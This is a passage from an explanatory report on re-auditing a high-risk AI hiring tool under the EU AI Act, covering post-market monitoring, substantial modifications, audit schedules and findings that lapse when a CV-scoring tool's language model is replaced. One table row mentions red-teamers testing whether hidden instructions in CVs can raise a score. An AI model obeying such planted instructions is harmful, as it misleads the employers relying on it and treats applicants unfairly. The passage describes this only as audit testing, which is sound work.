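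Post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system after its release, must continue until nobody uses the system. Under the draft, the provider must track whether its measures against risk are working and use feedback from the people affected. It must also define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, such as a single event, a number of events within a period or a gradual decline. The auditor would ask for these definitions and an example of a breach that led to action.

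The CV vendor can see the scores but not whom the retailer interviewed. If a provider needs the deployer's help to detect faults, the draft requires the provider to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. The auditor should check whether the retailer has ever sent the vendor any figures.

Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The provider must investigate and report an incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that a link is reasonably plausible. The first report can be incomplete. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

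The reporting deadline starts only once the vendor accepts that a link between its system and the harm is plausible, so a vendor that never accepts a link will never miss a deadline. The auditor should therefore also read the complaints the vendor decided not to report, and compare the date of each complaint with the date of that decision.

Each correction changes the system again, so it needs its own check. For instance, removing employment dates could make the tool worse at judging experience. The auditor should ask whether the vendor both confirmed that the correction worked and repeated the tests the tool had passed before.

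### When a change requires a new assessment

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will go on using it (Article 43(4)). A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

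Schnurr applies the definition to a hiring tool much like the one in this example. The vendor has assessed it for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the original assessment didn't cover these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified tool and have to get it assessed. The Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor, so the vendor's auditor might never learn of the changes.

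Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr finds no clear answer when a company starts using the tool for all its job roles, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and Schnurr wants them to include lists of changes that do and don't qualify.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that goes on learning after release are exempt from a new conformity assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. According to CEN-CENELEC's draft, the documentation can include the expected effect on performance, the steps for making the change, the tests and their numerical limits, and the combined effect of several changes.

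A provider therefore has a reason to plan for as many changes as it can. The vendor might state in its first assessment that it will replace the language model from time to time. Replacing a model isn't learning, so the vendor would have to rely on the general definition, which excludes any change the provider foresaw. It is unclear whether a vendor can foresee a model that doesn't exist yet. Requiring any new model to pass a test on 299 new pairs of CVs before release would at least stop some bad ones. An auditor shouldn't accept a plan that says only that the model may change, because it wouldn't keep any bad model from being released.

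Even when a change to a hiring tool is clearly a substantial modification, an independent auditor might not review the tool again, because the vendor would normally carry out the new assessment itself.

### Yearly, quarterly and event-triggered checks

Suppose the retailer's tool scores 40,000 CVs a year at an even rate, and a change introduces a fault that the next check will find. The number of applicants affected depends on when that check is scheduled.

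| Schedule | Where it applies | CVs scored before the next check, on average | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | New York's bias audits; Illinois's audits of frontier developers | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Quarterly | AIUC-1's tests of AI agents | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| After an event | New assessments under the EU AI Act | None, if the provider tests the change before release | No limit, if nobody recognises the change |

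If audits happen on fixed dates, nobody has to decide whether a change is important enough to require one. But a company that knows the date can postpone a risky release until the auditor has left. Scheduling audits in response to events avoids this, but usually relies on the company to report the events.

Brundage and colleagues would combine the schedules, checking each part of the system or company according to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the settings and behaviour of deployed systems. The CV vendor could similarly have a yearly review of how managers approve releases, a bias test for each release and a daily check on the scores.

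Combining frequent checks with a periodic audit is better than putting everything on one schedule, because the frequent checks are narrow enough to take little work. The periodic audit still has to cover the monitoring itself, including whether anyone raised an alarm's threshold after the alarm went off too often.

### Findings that state when they lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. The auditor would define in advance which changes matter. If one occurred, the finding would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower level of assurance until someone reviewed it. Companies would have to warn auditors of planned changes. Similarly, aviation rules require an organisation to apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets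 the requirements.

Suppose the auditor of the CV tool found that it reads at least 97% of employment dates correctly. The report could limit that finding to these conditions:

- the tool uses the model version and instructions listed in the report
- no more than 5% of the CVs are photographs
- the retailer uses the tool only for applicants to jobs in its shops

The 5% comes from the accuracy on each kind of CV. With 98% accuracy on typed documents and 80% on photographs, overall accuracy is 97.1% when 5% of CVs are photographs, and it falls below 97% when the share passes about 5.6%. The retailer can count photographs without an auditor, so it would know when to stop relying on the figure.

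Conditions are harder to write for findings that are less measurable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people haven't agreed how much a model's abilities must change before an auditor has to certify it again. If the conditions are too strict, the finding will lapse every week and customers will start to ignore the warnings. If they are too loose, the finding could stay in force long after it stopped being true. The auditor also needs a way to learn that a condition has failed without relying on the company, which would lose its certificate by admitting it.

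### When the supplier replaces the language model

Three months after the audit, the company that supplies the CV tool's language model replaces it with a newer one. The vendor changes nothing else, and some of the auditor's findings still hold.

| Finding in March | After the replacement | What to check or test |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff can change the scoring instructions | Survives | Nothing new |
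| The vendor tested and approved every release in the sample | Survives as a record of those releases | Whether the vendor also tested and approved the new model |
| The supplier must give notice before it changes the model | Survives if the contract is the same | When the notice arrived |
| A recruiter can overrule any score | Survives | Whether recruiters still do so with the new scores and explanations |
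| The model reads 98% of employment dates correctly | Lapses | Repeat the test on recent CVs |
| The tool passed 299 pairs of CVs that differed only in a career break | Lapses | Run 299 new pairs, with the same threshold |
| Red-teamers couldn't raise a score with hidden instructions | Lapses | Repeat the old attacks on the deployed tool and try new ones |
| Women in B advanced at half the rate of men in B | Survives as a record of last year's decisions | Score last year's CVs again with the new model, then count new decisions |

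When the model is replaced, the audit's findings about people and contracts mostly still hold, but those about the model's behaviour can no longer be relied on. The result of the test on career breaks holds only in part. The model reads the employment dates in a first step, and the vendor's software then removes them before the model scores the CV. The software still removes the dates after the model is replaced, but a more capable model may be better at inferring the break from the rest of the CV, so an upgrade could bring back the bias.

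The retailer's cut-off also needs a new test, even though nobody has changed it. Suppose the new model ranks applicants in the same order as the old one but scores each of them three points higher. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the share of applicants who pass the cut-off would rise from 28% to 39%. Of the 1,800 applicants in the earlier example, about 700 would reach a recruiter, compared with 500 before.

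Scoring last year's CVs again is the quickest way to see which applicants gain or lose, if the retailer may lawfully keep and use them. It can't show how recruiters will respond to the new scores, so the auditor still needs to count real decisions a few months later.

Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on the vendor's original plan and on the test results. Schnurr describes almost the same case, in which a new model significantly changes the tool's accuracy, and concludes that it depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. The vendor has to run the tests to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

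### The cost of auditing again

The main objection to frequent re-auditing is that it costs too much and favours large companies. Suppose a full audit of the CV tool costs €20,000 and the vendor needs one for each monthly release. The annual cost of €240,000 would be 12% of revenue for a vendor that earns €2 million, but 0.12% for one that earns €200 million. Schnurr adds that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. For example, a vendor might leave a known bias in place because correcting it would require another assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, would benefit from a narrow definition, but the concern is reasonable.

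The best reply is that the work required after a change can depend on the size of the change. Schnurr cites the European Commission's guide to product rules, under which a company that modifies a product needn't repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would need only a record of the change, rewording the scoring instructions would need the bias tests, and using the tool for promotions would need a full assessment.

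Repeating tests can also be fairly cheap. The 299 pairs and the 1,000 CVs for the date test total 1,598 CVs, about 0.3% of the 500,000 that the vendor's tool might score in a busy month. Most of the cost comes from preparing new CVs and having someone study the results.

A change should be judged by its effect on the scores, since one new sentence in the instructions can affect them more than a thousand lines of code. Small effects can also add up. Suppose the vendor accepts any release that lowers an impact ratio by less than 3% compared with the previous version. Twelve monthly releases that each lower it by 2% would all pass, and the ratio would fall from 0.95 to 0.75 in a year. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The vendor could catch the decline sooner by comparing each release with the version the auditor examined.

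Small vendors would still be at a disadvantage when a supplier replaces a model, because they have to repeat nearly every test of the tool's behaviour at a time they didn't choose. A contract that let them keep the old model for a few months would give them time to test the new one before any applicant depended on it.
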